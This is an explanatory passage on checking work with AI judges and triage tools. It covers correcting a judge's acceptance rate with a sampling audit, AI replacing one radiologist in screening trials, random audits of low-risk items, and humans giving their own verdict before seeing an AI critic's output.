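| AI triage | Checks every item once and risky ones twice | 1.15 readings in MASAI, compared with 2.07 | A low risk score means low risk | Errors with low scores get the least attention |

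An AI judge and a sampling audit make a natural pair, because the judge covers every item and the audit measures its mistakes. Suppose the judge accepts a share A of all items, and the audit shows that it accepts a share t of the right ones and f of the wrong ones. The true share of right items is then

(A − f) / (t − f)

If a judge with the Universal Verifier's rates, t = 0.69 and f = 0.08, accepts 40 percent of 10,000 attempts, the true success rate is about 52 percent. The correction fixes the overall rate but doesn't identify the attempts the judge got wrong. It will also be wrong if the auditors make the same mistakes as the judge, so it is worth spending money on slower and more varied checks for the audit.

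A model can also replace one of the human checkers. ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish screening trial, replaced one of the two radiologists with AI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist with AI found about 4 percent more cancers than two radiologists, and that AI alone found about 2 percent fewer. Both results met the trial's standard for being no worse than two radiologists. When a person and a model check each item, the requester pays for one human reading instead of two, and the checkers' mistakes may be less alike than those of two people.

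If triage software doesn't recognize a kind of error and gives it a low score, those errors all go to a single reader, who has been told that they are probably fine. A random audit can reduce this risk. Sending a small random share of the low-risk items to a second reader who can't see the score would show how often the first reader misses errors. As with reCAPTCHA's unflagged words, finding rare errors requires a large sample. If the first reader misses an error in one low-risk item in 1,000, the audit needs about 3,000 items to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one missed error.

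When a person works with a critic, it matters whether they examine the item before or after seeing the critic's output. In MASAI, radiologists looked at each image before turning on the marks, and in the test of the Universal Verifier, annotators gave their own verdict before reading the software's. People who look first without help may find what the critic missed, and this takes only a little longer because they have to examine the item anyway. It also leaves a record of every verdict they changed. The requester can have an expert settle a sample of those cases to learn whether the critic's output is making verdicts more or less accurate.
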